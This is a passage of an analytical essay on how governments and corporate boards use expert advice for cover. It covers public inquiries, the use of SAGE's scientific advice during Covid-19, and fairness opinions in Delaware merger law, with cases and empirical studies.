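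Counting adopted recommendations can exaggerate a commission's influence, because some reforms would have happened without it. A president who already wants a reform also has reason to appoint a panel that is likely to recommend it. Tama notes that presidents can use commissions to assert power over government agencies. If they do, a high adoption rate for panels created by the executive may partly reflect substantiating use. Cases in which a government adopted a proposal it had opposed are more informative.

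Alastair Stark, who studies public policy in Australia, considers what governments learn from inquiries as well as whether they formally adopt the recommendations. He compared four inquiries, in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and concluded that inquiries can produce real lessons after a crisis, though he later wrote that they sometimes fail to bring about reform. The four were of different types, including a royal commission on bushfires and an independent review that was not a formal public inquiry, so the success of one may be weak evidence about the others. In *Public inquiries and policy design*, Stark and Sophie Yates treat inquiries as tools that governments can design well or badly. If they are right, a poor record of reform does not necessarily mean that ministers never wanted reform.

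### Who checks what happens next

The New Statesman (2025) reported that no legal mechanism in Britain ensures that governments carry out an inquiry's recommendations. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government told the magazine that pressing for implementation is mostly left to survivors and victims, who depend on media coverage to put pressure on politicians.

A parliamentary committee reviewed the public inquiry system in 2024. According to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries under scrutiny*, it warned that disasters could recur because governments had failed to implement inquiries' recommendations, and called for a formal process, overseen by a committee of Parliament, to monitor their implementation. It also strongly criticised the government for not acting on the recommendations of the committee that had reviewed the system ten years earlier.

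*How can the government ensure inquiries are set up to succeed?* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) reports that a record 27 inquiries were under way by December 2025 and that the government had announced seven that year. The Institute for Government (2025) found that government and public bodies too often fail to deliver change after an inquiry. It also noted that several recent inquiries, including those into the Post Office and infected blood scandals, followed earlier investigations that had not got to the root of the problem. An investigation that fails to satisfy people may therefore only delay a larger one.

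*Public inquiries* (Williams, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, proposes a Council of Inquiries that would report to Parliament on implementation. Williams also objects that ministers alone decide whether to hold an inquiry, even when they are responsible for the institution under scrutiny (Nuffield Foundation, *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system*).

Without systematic monitoring, nobody can say reliably what share of inquiry recommendations British governments implement. Even an accurate count could mislead. If an inquiry made 50 recommendations and a government adopted 45 minor changes to training and guidance but rejected the five that cost money, its implementation rate would be 90 per cent. Useful monitoring would also have to record which recommendations mattered most, and whether departments changed what they did after claiming to accept a recommendation.

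Monitoring could also affect whether ministers appoint inquiries. A minister who wants an inquiry only to delay a decision risks less if she can accept the report in public and then neglect it. If she knew that Parliament would hear every year which recommendations her department had ignored, she might narrow the inquiry's remit or refuse to appoint one. Williams's objection to ministers' control over appointments therefore matters for implementation too, since a monitor can follow up only the inquiries that ministers allow.

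## Scientific advisers during the Covid-19 pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments took scientific advice while deciding whether to close schools and keep people at home, and ministers often announced their decisions with a scientist beside them. The scientist's presence could make a harsh policy easier to accept. It also gave ministers someone to blame if the policy failed.

### Committees made to take the blame

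Many governments already had public health agencies in 2020 but set up temporary scientific committees. In *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023), Koppl, Pronin and colleagues argue that governments create such committees to excuse unpopular policies and take the blame if things go wrong.

Koppl and colleagues start from a dilemma in the work of Weaver and Hood. Experts make useful scapegoats, but relying on them limits a government's freedom to choose, and experts can blame the government in return. They think a temporary committee eases this dilemma in four ways. It is compact, official and easy to recognise, which makes it easy to blame. The government can create it at will and replace it with a more compliant one. The government also controls its mandate and membership, so it can pick experts who agree with one another and with ministers. Because the members are scientists, ministers can present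 the committee as an outside authority that any responsible government must obey.

Koppl and colleagues studied six countries and conclude that Britain, Italy, Poland, Uganda and the United States used temporary advisory bodies, while Sweden did not. In Poland, for example, the prime minister set up a Medical Council in November 2020. Thirteen of its 17 members resigned in January 2022 in protest that the government was ignoring their recommendations. A week later he abolished the council and created another with 29 members, including social and economic experts.

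Sweden relied on its standing Public Health Agency and the state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. Koppl and colleagues attribute this to the government's weakness. It held office under a 2019 agreement with two other parties that bound it to a 73-point programme, which was strongly pro-business in parts. In their view, a lockdown would have broken the agreement, so the government would not have benefited from a committee that left it free to choose. Sweden's constitution also forbids ministers to run agencies directly, and Tegnell was in a good position to challenge ministers.

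### Other reasons to form a committee

Koppl and colleagues used the six countries to form hypotheses rather than to test them. They infer governments' motives from how governments staffed and treated their committees. But a government that needed expertise urgently would also assemble a committee quickly, fill it with epidemiologists and give it a prominent role.

The order of events in Poland and Uganda fits the theory poorly, because both governments imposed their first lockdowns before they had a committee to blame. Polish ministers often said that they had consulted experts but did not publish the names until 20 May 2020, and it is hard to shift blame onto anonymous experts. Uganda created its national task force in June, and many of its members came from government ministries. The Polish resignations also count against the claim that members of temporary committees seldom turn against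 the government.

Koppl and colleagues add that Sweden's Public Health Agency was itself a convenient scapegoat, which makes the Swedish case a weak test. If a standing agency and a new committee can both take the blame, a government's choice between them is poor evidence of whether it wanted a scapegoat.

Britain's main advisory body, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), existed before the pandemic, but Koppl and colleagues count it as temporary because the government activates it afresh for each emergency, with no formal criteria for membership. According to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the report of Britain's public inquiry into the government's decisions, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, convened the first meeting on 22 January 2020. On this account, officials rather than ministers chose the scientists. Vallance and Chris Whitty,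 England's chief medical officer, drew up the list with SAGE's secretariat and included people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola.

The membership was narrow, as Koppl and colleagues would expect. Leon Danon, a disease modeller who took part, told the inquiry that researchers from two London institutions dominated SAGE's modelling group and that this made its advice less robust. But Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science group, said there had been no time or money for a systematic search for members. SAGE also issued a single consensus view that left out minority opinions, and a unanimous panel is easier to blame. However, the practice of issuing a consensus view came from a 2010 review of the response to swine flu.

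Public Health England was not an obvious substitute for university scientists either. Its budget was £287 million in 2019–20, and Vallance told the inquiry that outsourcing research to universities had restricted the agency's scientific capacity. A government in that position would need university scientists whether or not it was worried about blame.

Koppl and colleagues treat the presence of officials from 10 Downing Street, who regularly observed SAGE meetings, as a means of control. Observers could ask questions or clarify a point, but otherwise did not contribute. They may have made the scientists more cautious, but a government that meant to use the advice would also have sent observers.

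### "Following the science"

Ministers can use a committee for cover even if nobody created it for that purpose. Early in the pandemic, British ministers repeatedly described their decisions as "led by the science". Inverarity (2020), in *Don't blame the scientists*, observed that they said this even when asked about the country's economic prospects. Vallance corrected the phrase, telling a parliamentary committee that decisions were "informed by science" but not led by it (Atkinson, 2020, *The policy dynamics of COVID-19*).

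In *Public Health Decision-making is More Than Just "Following the Science"*, MacAulay, Fafard and colleagues identified incidents in a sample of national newspapers from Australia, Canada and the UK in which national or regional leaders said that science had led their choices on matters such as face masks, border closures and mass events. Their 2023 analysis covered March to September 2020, according to Global Strategy Lab's *GSL's New Analysis Of The 'Follow The Science' Rhetoric*. Leaders often stressed either the central role of their advisers or the importance of expert guidelines, and in both cases they appeared to distance themselves from their own decisions.

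In *Just following the science*, Fafard and Cassola describe how leaders first used references to scientific advice to justify policy, and later used them as "a shield to fend off criticism". This is a shift from symbolic use to cover. Some politicians, and some of their opponents, presented chief medical officers as the decision-makers. Fafard and Cassola object that this weakens ministerial responsibility, the convention that elected ministers answer for what the government decides.

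*The illusion and implications of just following the science COVID-19 messaging*, in The Conversation, also points out that politicians can deflect responsibility onto either a vague process or a named public servant. Blaming "the science" is safer for a politician because, like the algorithm that Boris Johnson blamed for England's exam grades, it cannot dispute the blame. A named official can respond, but the public can also threaten them.

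The newspaper evidence is stronger on whether politicians used the phrase this way than on how often they did. The researchers selected incidents in which leaders invoked science, so their sample cannot show how often leaders took responsibility themselves.

### What British ministers asked for and did

The inquiry's Module 2 report, published on 20 November 2025, is a better guide to how ministers used advice because the inquiry had access to witnesses and private notes. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. They often did not know what the government was trying to achieve. Hallett found that ministers had not clearly stated their objectives or "red lines". She also found that some requests were too vague and others required more detail than the evidence could support.

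Ministers' silence about which measures they would accept affected what the scientists studied. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. When ministers said they were following the science, they were therefore relying partly on advice that their silence had shaped.

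The table compares the advice with the government's actions, using the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* and, for early March, a BBC account of the full report.

| Period in 2020 | Advice | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | SAGE experts were cautious about a lockdown | Tried to slow the spread, with advisory restrictions from 16 March |
| By 23 March | Clear and compelling advice to lock down | Imposed a lockdown |
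| Early July | Easing restrictions in England was high-risk | Eased most of them on 4 July |
| September and October | Warnings as cases rose | Imposed weak restrictions in England, then a second lockdown on 5 November |

The March lockdown looks like instrumental use of advice, since ministers adopted a drastic policy that their advisers had come to support. Ministers went against advice in July and the autumn, so "following the science" did not accurately describe their conduct over the year.

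It was more accurate in early March, when the government made its most damaging mistake. The inquiry concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The scientists did not know how widely the virus had spread, and according to the BBC, Vallance said they had been "wrong" to think they could control the outbreak with precision. Advisers who make a serious error deserve part of the blame, but the inquiry held the four governments of the UK responsible for acting too late, so their advisers' caution did little to protect them from its criticism.

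Johnson also sought advice outside SAGE, and on 20 September 2020 he met Tegnell and a group of dissenting scientists. The inquiry treats this as a sign that decision-makers were willing to hear other views. Johnson may instead have wanted support for looser restrictions, and the meeting alone is not enough to tell. In either case, he would have had less reason to look elsewhere if SAGE's experts had been compliant.

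SAGE's scientists seldom learned what happened to their advice. One said that it "often appeared to disappear into a black hole", and Yardley said that they could only guess which decisions it had affected. Vallance and Whitty deliberately did not report discussions within government back to SAGE, which helped to keep politics out of its advice, so the lack of feedback may not mean that ministers wanted the committee more than its findings. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 taskforce attended SAGE meetings, which is consistent with officials wanting to use the findings.

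### Harm to advisers

In autumn 2020 the government publicly justified the second lockdown partly with draft "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which estimated the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. When events turned out better, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions. The criticism was unfair, because a lockdown that worked was bound to make the scenarios look too gloomy.

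The government may have used the scenarios as it did out of confusion rather than a calculated attempt to shift blame. Ministers often failed to distinguish a scenario from a forecast, and Vallance's private notes from that year describe Johnson as "bamboozled" and unable to grasp doubling times. The modellers' reputations suffered whatever the motive.

Some advisers received threats and abuse. In a passage reposted by the local blog East Devon Watch in *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry said that the government's repeated talk of following the science and the secrecy of its economic and social advice gave the misleading impression that SAGE alone determined its decisions. This impression, the inquiry said, "may have contributed" to the hostility. Few officials who use an adviser for cover would consider this harm, because it falls on the adviser. The abuse can also harm later governments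 if it leads good scientists to refuse to serve.

The inquiry recommended standard terms of appointment for members of scientific advisory groups. These would set out each member's role, responsibility and likely time commitment, and provide support services, advice on personal and online security, and pay for time away from their usual job. The UK Government (2026) replied that it already gave SAGE participants guidance on their roles, wellbeing services and security, and would review the terms by 2027. On pay, it promised only guidance on when it might compensate universities, companies and other institutions whose staff contribute extensively.

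A second recommendation would make it harder for ministers to misrepresent advice. The inquiry wants governments to publish scientific, economic and social advice, along with the minutes of expert groups, at the earliest opportunity during a major emergency. It would allow exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. The government said it would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but did not promise the same for economic and social advice. It also reserved the right to weigh the risks of disclosure against factors including "public opinion". A government could use that exception to withhold the objections most likely to embarrass it.

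Publishing advice may not be enough to make ministers follow it. The government began publishing SAGE's advice on 29 May 2020, before it eased restrictions in July and resisted tighter ones in the autumn. But publication lets others check later whether the advisers agreed with a decision, which protects the advisers from blame for choices they opposed.

### Whether an expert's endorsement wins support

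Koppl and colleagues cite evidence that involving experts in managing the pandemic increased citizens' trust. Two experiments in May 2020 suggest that attaching an expert's name to particular measures did less to increase support for them.

For *Expert authority and support for COVID-19 measures in Germany and the UK*, Heinzel and Liese (2021) surveyed about 2,000 people in each country. Everyone read a recommendation to suspend mass meetings, close workplaces and schools, and reduce public transport, then rated their support on a six-point scale. One group read only that "it is recommended". Each of the other four groups was told that the recommendation came from a different source: the national health ministry, a public health institute, a leading university or the World Health Organization (WHO).

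On average, naming the ministry, the institute or the WHO made no measurable difference to support for the measures, while naming Oxford University slightly reduced support in Britain. The effect depended on how much people trusted the institution's expertise. The WHO's name increased support among the roughly one-quarter of respondents who rated its expertise very highly, and reduced it among the roughly one-quarter who rated it lowest. People who thought highly of the experts also tended to support the measures without any endorsement, so the endorsement mostly persuaded people who were already favourable.

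Heinzel and Liese did not randomly assign participants' opinions of the experts, so some people may have rated the experts poorly because they disliked the restrictions. Participants had also been hearing from scientists for weeks, and those who were shown no institution's name may have assumed that experts backed the measures anyway. This would make an endorsement look less effective than it might be for a new policy.

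In *Dangerous liaisons*, Farjam, Bianchi and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond when politicians and scientists recommend restrictions together. They used Facebook to recruit 1,131 adults in Lombardy, one of Italy's hardest-hit regions. Participants read about restrictions recommended by scientists, politicians or both, or with no source named. They could then ask for more information, and could give up a lottery ticket worth €1 to support a Covid-19 charity. They also rated seven enforcement measures, including higher fines and several versions of a contact-tracing app.

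The study's estimates imply that, compared with naming nobody in the text, naming scientists alone raised the odds of donating by about 50 per cent, while naming scientists and politicians together lowered them by about 40 per cent. Naming scientists alone also led to more requests for information, but naming them with politicians did not.

The results for the enforcement measures were different. Farjam wrote in a blog post about the experiment that people supported measures less when scientists and politicians presented them together than when scientists did so alone. The paper's estimates point that way, but the difference is small and uncertain. Support fell more clearly when politicians were the only source. When politicians and scientists presented the measures together, support was about the same as with no source at all. A politician who wants stricter enforcement may therefore do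 better presenting it with a scientist than alone, even if the scientist alone would be more persuasive. The sample was three-quarters women and unusually well educated, so the effects may be larger or smaller in Lombardy as a whole.

Neither experiment measured blame. Participants judged measures before the results were known. An endorsement that wins no support for a measure beforehand might still protect a minister from blame if the measure fails. It might also increase the blame if people conclude that she hid behind her advisers. The experiment on advice outlined earlier could use real cases from the pandemic, since scientists had supported some failed decisions, such as the delay in early March, and warned against others, such as the easing in July.

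## Fairness opinions: how a bank's letter protects a board

Company directors who consult a bank can gain legal protection, while a minister who consults scientists can only hope that the public will blame her less if her policy fails. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies because they are incorporated there, protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert. A board about to sell its company therefore usually obtains a fairness opinion, a letter in which a financial adviser states that the price is fair from a financial point of view.

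### What the letter contains

An investment bank or a specialist valuation firm writes the letter, normally after presenting its analysis to the board (Damodaran, 2016, *Fairness Opinions*). Stout, a firm that sells fairness opinions, says the letter runs two to four pages and that boards usually obtain it when the deal is about to close. Asking this late is weaker evidence of a wish for cover here than elsewhere, because nobody can judge a price before a buyer has offered one. But by the time the board requests the letter, it has usually committed itself to the deal, and a refusal would be awkward for everyone.

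Much of the letter describes what the bank did not do. Oesterle's *Fairness Opinions as Magic Pieces of Paper* reports that banks commonly say they made no independent investigation and relied on figures from the company's staff. In a management buyout, the company's own managers are among the buyers, so the bank may be using forecasts from people who want a low price. The bank does not tell shareholders how to vote, and a fair price need not be the highest one available. A board fighting off a hostile bid asks for the opposite opinion, that the price is "grossly inadequate".

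American law almost never requires a fairness opinion, although Stout notes an exception in California for certain offers by insiders. Saul Cohen, then general counsel of the investment bank Drexel Burnham, described the letter as a "magic" piece of paper that people need to close deals. Carney (1992) similarly wrote in *Fairness Opinions* that the letters mainly protected directors and decisions they had already made. Oesterle disagreed with Carney about what to do but agreed that boards want the letters chiefly as a defence against lawsuits. Persuading shareholders is secondary, since a board's own recommendation is usually enough.

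### Fees that depend on the deal

The bank that writes the letter often also advises on the sale, for a fee it earns only if the sale goes through. It makes sense for a seller to pay an adviser this way because it encourages the adviser to find a buyer. The arrangement is harder to defend when the same bank also judges whether the price is fair.

Oesterle's main example is Metromedia, an American broadcaster. In 1983 its chief executive, John Kluge, and three other senior officers offered to take the company private for about $1.1 billion, or roughly $40 a share. Directors outside the buying group hired two banks, Shearson Lehman and Bear Stearns. Both valued the company at $1.114 billion, which added 69 cents a share to the offer. Shareholders later alleged that just over $3 million of Shearson's $4 million fee depended on the deal succeeding, and that Bear Stearns was to receive $500,000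 up front and another $2 million if it did. If so, each bank would have lost about four-fifths of its fee by stopping the deal.

Metromedia used the opinions to settle a shareholders' lawsuit and included them in the material it sent to shareholders, who voted overwhelmingly for the sale. Within two years the new owners had sold the company's assets for $4.5 billion, a price that would have given the old shareholders about $84 more a share. The old shareholders sued the banks, but New York's highest court dismissed the case because the earlier settlement had released the banks too. Asset prices can change a lot in two years, so the later sales do not prove that the valuations were dishonest. But the alleged fees gave both banks a strong reason not to look for a higher figure.

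### The sale of Trans Union

Boards began to ask for these letters routinely after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for selling a company too hastily. The company, Trans Union, leased railway cars and had more tax credits than it could use. Its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was approaching retirement at 65. In September 1980 he settled on a price of $55 a share without consulting the board. He asked the controller whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay it within five years from the company's cash flow and the sale of some weaker divisions. The price therefore reflected what a buyer could finance, which may be quite different from what the company was worth.

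Van Gorkom took the price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to it and demanded an answer by Sunday 21 September. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday, told almost nobody what it was about, and did not invite the company's investment bank. He told his senior managers about the deal an hour before the meeting, and nearly all of them opposed it.

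The directors heard a 20-minute talk and had no documents to study. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, told them he considered $55 to be near the bottom of the fair range, and nobody asked him why. A lawyer advised them that shareholders might sue if the board refused the offer, and that the law did not require a fairness opinion. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, although neither he nor any other director had read it.

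The shares had been trading at about $38, so Pritzker was paying a premium of around 45 per cent, and holders of nearly 70 per cent of the shares later voted for the merger. A lower court sided with the directors, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It found them grossly negligent because they had not learned how Van Gorkom arrived at the price, knew nothing about the value of the company as a whole, and had decided in two hours when there was no emergency. Nobody had alleged fraud or self-dealing. The premium did not help the directors, since they believed that the stock market undervalued the company.

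Justice McNeilly, dissenting in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, called the majority's opinion a "comedy of errors" and objected mainly that it underestimated what the directors knew. Four of the five outside directors were chief executives, and the fifth had been dean of a business school. Van Gorkom was less likely to mislead directors with that experience, but they could not know from experience how he had chosen the $55 price.

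Stout attributes the ruling partly to the absence of a fairness opinion, but the majority wrote that an outside valuation was not essential and that the law did not require a banker's opinion. Insiders are often better placed to gather the relevant facts, and the board could have asked Romans for a proper study in the 36 hours left before the deadline. Delaware judges have repeated many times since that the law does not require a banker's opinion, including in the Court of Chancery's *Muoio v. Crown Media* (2011).

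Boards had sound reasons to buy the letters anyway. The court had not specified how much information was enough, and a bank's letter was easy to show a judge. Carney suggested that the ruling could be called the "Investment Bankers' Civil Relief Act of 1985". Yet a bank could probably have called the $55 sale price fair, since Romans's department had produced a range of $55 to $65 for a buyout. The directors would then have been much safer, but the shareholders would have received the same price.

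### Good faith, but not blind reliance

Two rules protect Delaware directors. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Anyone who claims the directors were uninformed must show gross negligence. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports or opinions from people they reasonably believe to be experts in the matter.

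Section 141(e) did not protect Trans Union's directors. The court held that a report must be relevant to the decision and that reliance must be in good faith, "not blind". Van Gorkom had described an agreement he had not read, and Romans had studied how much a buyer could borrow. By the same reasoning, directors who receive a fairness opinion should read it critically and ask how the bank reached its answer.

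In the 1986 case *Hanson Trust*, a federal appeals court faulted another board for accepting a fairness opinion too readily. Carney saw the ruling's effect on the same bankers in a later deal, where they made every effort to record that further information would not change their opinion. Such a record may satisfy a judge who wants to see that somebody asked questions, but it is poor evidence that the answers could have affected the decision.

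Soon after the Trans Union ruling, Delaware allowed companies to exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Demand for fairness opinions did not collapse, which suggests that directors wanted them for more than avoiding such damages. The exemption does not cover disloyalty, and shareholders who sue over a buyout often accuse directors of putting their own interests first. A court can also block a careless sale without ordering any director to pay. A fairness opinion remains useful in both situations, and it can help persuade shareholders.

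The cost of asking, *c* in the earlier model of cover, is also unusually low for the directors. The company pays the bank, so a director gets personal protection and bears only a tiny part of the fee through any shares he owns.

### How one company can be worth 1,111 or 2,000

A bank can reach very different values without using an unreasonable assumption. One common method estimates the cash that a company will produce each year and discounts later cash, because investors prefer money now and want compensation for risk. Suppose that next year's cash flow is 100, that it grows at a constant rate *g*, and that investors require an annual return of *d*, the discount rate. The company is worth

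100/(1 + *d*) + 100(1 + *g*)/(1 + *d*)² + 100(1 + *g*)²/(1 + *d*)³ + …

As long as *d* is larger than *g*, this endless sum comes to 100/(*d* − *g*). The result depends on the gap between the two rates, so a small change in either can have a large effect.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Gap | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2% | 9 points | 1,111 |
| 10% | 3% | 7 points | 1,429 |
| 9% | 4% | 5 points | 2,000 |

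An analyst could defend any row of this table for many ordinary companies. Moving each rate by only two points raises the value by 80 per cent. If the stock market values the company at 1,000, a bank that reports the whole range can call an offer fair at any premium from 11 to 100 per cent, which covers most serious offers.

A bank can also support either side of the same offer. If the bid is 1,400 and the board wants to sell to the company's managers, the bank can use assumptions between the first and second rows, which give a range of 1,111 to 1,429, and find the price fair. If the board wants to repel a hostile bidder, the bank can use assumptions between the second and third rows, which give a range of 1,429 to 2,000, and find the same price inadequate.

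Real valuations have differed about as widely. Carney lists court cases in which estimates ran from $53 to $85 a share for Shell Oil and from $52 to $122 for United States Sugar. In another case, a bank valued a company at $45 a share in response to a hostile bid, then within a year called $38.50 fair in a friendly deal.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How Fair are Fairness Opinions?* (2008) gives a starker example from the rescue of Bear Stearns, which was close to bankruptcy. On 16 March 2008 the bank Lazard advised Bear Stearns's board that J.P. Morgan's offer of $2 a share was fair. Eight days later, after shareholders objected and J.P. Morgan raised the offer, Lazard advised that $10 was fair. The two opinions could both be right, because shareholders who might otherwise get nothing would be better off at either price. But if so, the first opinion gave them no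 idea that the buyer would pay five times as much.

Oesterle argued that honest imprecision could not explain the pattern of mistakes. If banks were merely guessing, they should overvalue companies in management buyouts about as often as they undervalue them, yet he found few errors that hurt the board that was paying. However, his examples came from lawsuits, which skews the sample. A bank that valued a company too highly would probably force the managers to raise their bid or give up, and no shareholder would sue over that. Statistical studies of many deals can test for bias more reliably.

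### Whether a bad letter should count against the board

Oesterle complained mainly that courts used "a one-way gate". They treated good-faith reliance on a fairness opinion as evidence of care, but if the opinion turned out to be contrived, the board was no worse off in court than one that had never sought an opinion. He wanted judges to count a contrived opinion against the directors who commissioned it, as a sign that they had tried to mislead shareholders or had not bothered to find a reputable expert. He acknowledged three cases in which courts had already done so.

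As Oesterle recounts, Lucian Bebchuk and Marcel Kahan wanted banks to disclose how they defined a fair price, and courts to give less weight to an opinion if the bank's fee was contingent or it had other business with the company. Ted Fiflis wanted shareholders to be able to sue banks directly for careless opinions. Oesterle thought such suits would expose banks to liability hundreds or thousands of times their fees, and that banks would respond by refusing the riskiest deals, where shareholders most need a check.

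Carney replied that the law should do nothing. He regarded the opinions as a tax that judges had imposed on deals by second-guessing boards, and thought new liability would only raise it. He saw no standard by which a court could tell a careless guess from an unlucky one, because a banker has to guess what unknown buyers might pay, while an accountant checks records of past events. He recalled one sale in which the buyer, apparently knowing something the seller could not imagine, offered a price so high that the bankers declined to name a fair range.

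He also thought that shareholders had better protection elsewhere. Buyers nearly always pay more than the market price, independent directors have reputations to lose, and courts can set aside a sale that insiders controlled. Shareholders who distrust buyouts could even ban them in the company's charter. Oesterle answered that managers would block such a ban, and that a premium over the market price proves little when the buyers know more about the company than the market does.

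Carney makes a good case against suing bankers over honest errors, but his argument also undermines the protection directors get from fairness opinions. If a court cannot tell a good opinion from a bad one, it has little basis for treating either as evidence of care. Oesterle made the related point that judges must examine an opinion's contents anyway to decide whether a board relied on it reasonably. Carney would not have minded courts giving the letters less weight, since he thought courts should never have pressed boards to buy them.

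In *Fairness Opinions*, Davidoff (2006) urged Delaware's courts to drop what he saw as an implicit requirement for an opinion when the market had set the price. In other deals, he thought judges should treat an opinion as only one indication of whether the board had taken care. This would reduce the legal benefit of buying an opinion without requiring judges to decide what a company was worth.

Oesterle predicted in 1992 that courts would "catch on" and that a short, unexplained letter would become a warning sign, but boards have continued to buy short letters.

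### When the bank had to pay

Delaware's judges held a bank liable instead over the sale of the ambulance company Rural/Metro. The Delaware Supreme Court's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2015) describes how a committee of Rural's board hired RBC as its main adviser in late 2010. At the time, private equity firms were preparing to bid for the parent company of Rural's largest competitor. RBC expected that running a sale of Rural would help it win the financing work for those bids, which one of its bankers called its most important fee opportunity in healthcare. Three directors also had personal reasons to want a quick sale.

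Warburg Pincus, a private equity firm, bought Rural in June 2011 for $17.25 a share. According to Quimbee's summary of *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis*, RBC had lowered its valuation of Rural to make Warburg's offer look better. The trial court found that the directors had breached their duty of care and that RBC had helped them do it. The court put the shareholders' loss at $91.3 million and ordered RBC to pay 83 per cent of it, or $75.8 million. The directors had already agreed to settle for $6.6 million, and Moelis, the company's second adviser, for $5 million.

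The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in November 2015, the first time it had held a financial adviser liable to shareholders for aiding a board's breach of duty (Shearman & Sterling, 2015). Rural's charter exempted careless directors from damages, but the exemption did not cover the bank. The bank also could not reduce the damages it owed by claiming a share from directors who would have been exempt.

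The directors were well covered financially, since their settlement equalled about 7 per cent of the damages. But their advisers' involvement did not prevent the court from finding that they had breached their duty, and the published judgment describes their private motives in detail.

The ruling does little to close Oesterle's one-way gate. A bank is liable only if it knowingly takes part in the directors' breach, a requirement the court stressed, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Provides Guidance on Aiding-and-Abetting Liability for Financial Advisors* (Micheletti, 2016). The judges also rejected the idea of advisers as gatekeepers, according to the full headline of Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Rural/Metro Affirms $76 Million Judgment*. A bank that produces a poor valuation in good faith still risks little under this ruling, and so does a board that relies on that valuation.

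### Disclosure of conflicts

Regulators allow contingent fees but require firms to disclose them. FINRA, the body through which American securities firms regulate themselves, adopted its rule on fairness opinions in December 2007, after the SEC approved it in *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 4 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2007). Under FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions*, a firm that expects public shareholders to see its opinion must disclose in the letter whether its pay depends on the deal closing. It must also disclose any significant paid relationship with either side in the past two years, and whether it independently checked the company's figures. If the firm uses a committee to approve opinions, people from outside the deal team must take part in the review.

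The rule does not require the firm to state how much of its fee is contingent. A Metromedia shareholder reading such a letter would have learned that the banks had a reason to approve the deal, but not that four-fifths of their pay was said to depend on it.

Even full disclosure of a bank's conflicts would leave most of the board's protection in place. Disclosure can weaken protection that depends on shareholders not knowing about a conflict, but a board can still cite the opinion in court under section 141(e). That defence would weaken only if judges held that directors who knew about a serious conflict could not reasonably rely on the bank.

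As of July 2026, FINRA's published rule shows no amendment since December 2008. Delaware's law has been less settled. Thompson (2025) notes that from 2024 onwards courts issued a series of decisions, legislation changed and companies moved to other states, but leaves open whether this will disrupt longstanding patterns in corporate law. Directors would not necessarily lose their protection if their company moved, because nearly every state had a similar rule on relying on experts when Carney was writing in 1992.

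## Fairness opinions: what the deal data show

Financial economists have used companies' regulatory filings to compare hundreds or thousands of mergers, including deals that did not end in court.

If directors bought fairness opinions only for cover, the valuations would follow the agreed price and investors would learn nothing from them. Directors would buy more opinions when lawsuits became more likely, and banks would tend to choose valuations that made a suit harder to win. If the opinions are informative, their valuations should predict what share prices do not already reflect, such as how a company performs after its sale falls through. Share prices should also move when the valuations become public.

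A fairness opinion could both inform directors and give them cover. The verdict does little to show how directors used it, because published opinions almost always call the price fair. If an adviser finds the price unfair, the board can renegotiate or walk away, and outsiders may never see the finding. *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions* (Liu, 2015) reprints an exception, in which one opinion calls the initial price unfair and a later one calls the revised price fair. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing deals with and without opinions, or from the valuations behind the verdicts.

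### Lower prices but worse reactions

Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, compared deals from 1994 to 2003. In their data, 80 per cent of targets (the companies being sold) and 37 per cent of buyers obtained a fairness opinion. A target's opinion had no effect on the outcome of the deal. That would fit with target boards buying opinions for legal protection, but it is weak evidence because so few targets go without one, and those few may be unusual in other ways. Liu, who checked merger filings by hand for a later period, found that 98.5 per cent of targets had an opinion.

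The law may also affect how seriously investors take fairness opinions. Switzerland, Germany and Austria have significantly different rules on when companies need one. Lobe and Schenk, in *Fairness Opinions and Capital Markets*, found that the opinions created value for target shareholders in Switzerland, while investors in Germany and Austria did not consider them important.

Kisgen and colleagues found that buyers with a fairness opinion paid a lower premium over the target's market price, and an even lower one if several advisers gave opinions. Yet these buyers' own shares returned 2.3 per cent less when the deal was announced than those of buyers without an opinion.

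A buyer with a fairness opinion can pay a lower premium and still do worse from the deal, because its gain depends on what it gets as well as what it pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies worth $1,000 million each buy separate targets, each valued by the market at $200 million. The first has no opinion, pays a 40 per cent premium ($80 million) and gains $90 million from combining the businesses. It is $10 million better off, so its shares rise by 1 per cent. The second has an opinion and pays a 30 per cent premium ($60 million), but gains only $47 million from combining the businesses. It loses $13 million, so its shares fall by 1.3 per cent.

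Kisgen and colleagues conclude that investors are sceptical of deals in which the buyer has a fairness opinion, particularly when the buyer pays a high premium. On this view, a board that pays for an opinion when most buyers do not may know that its plan is hard to defend. That would be consistent with seeking cover, although a board that sincerely wanted advice would also want the most help with its riskiest plans.

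### The selection problem

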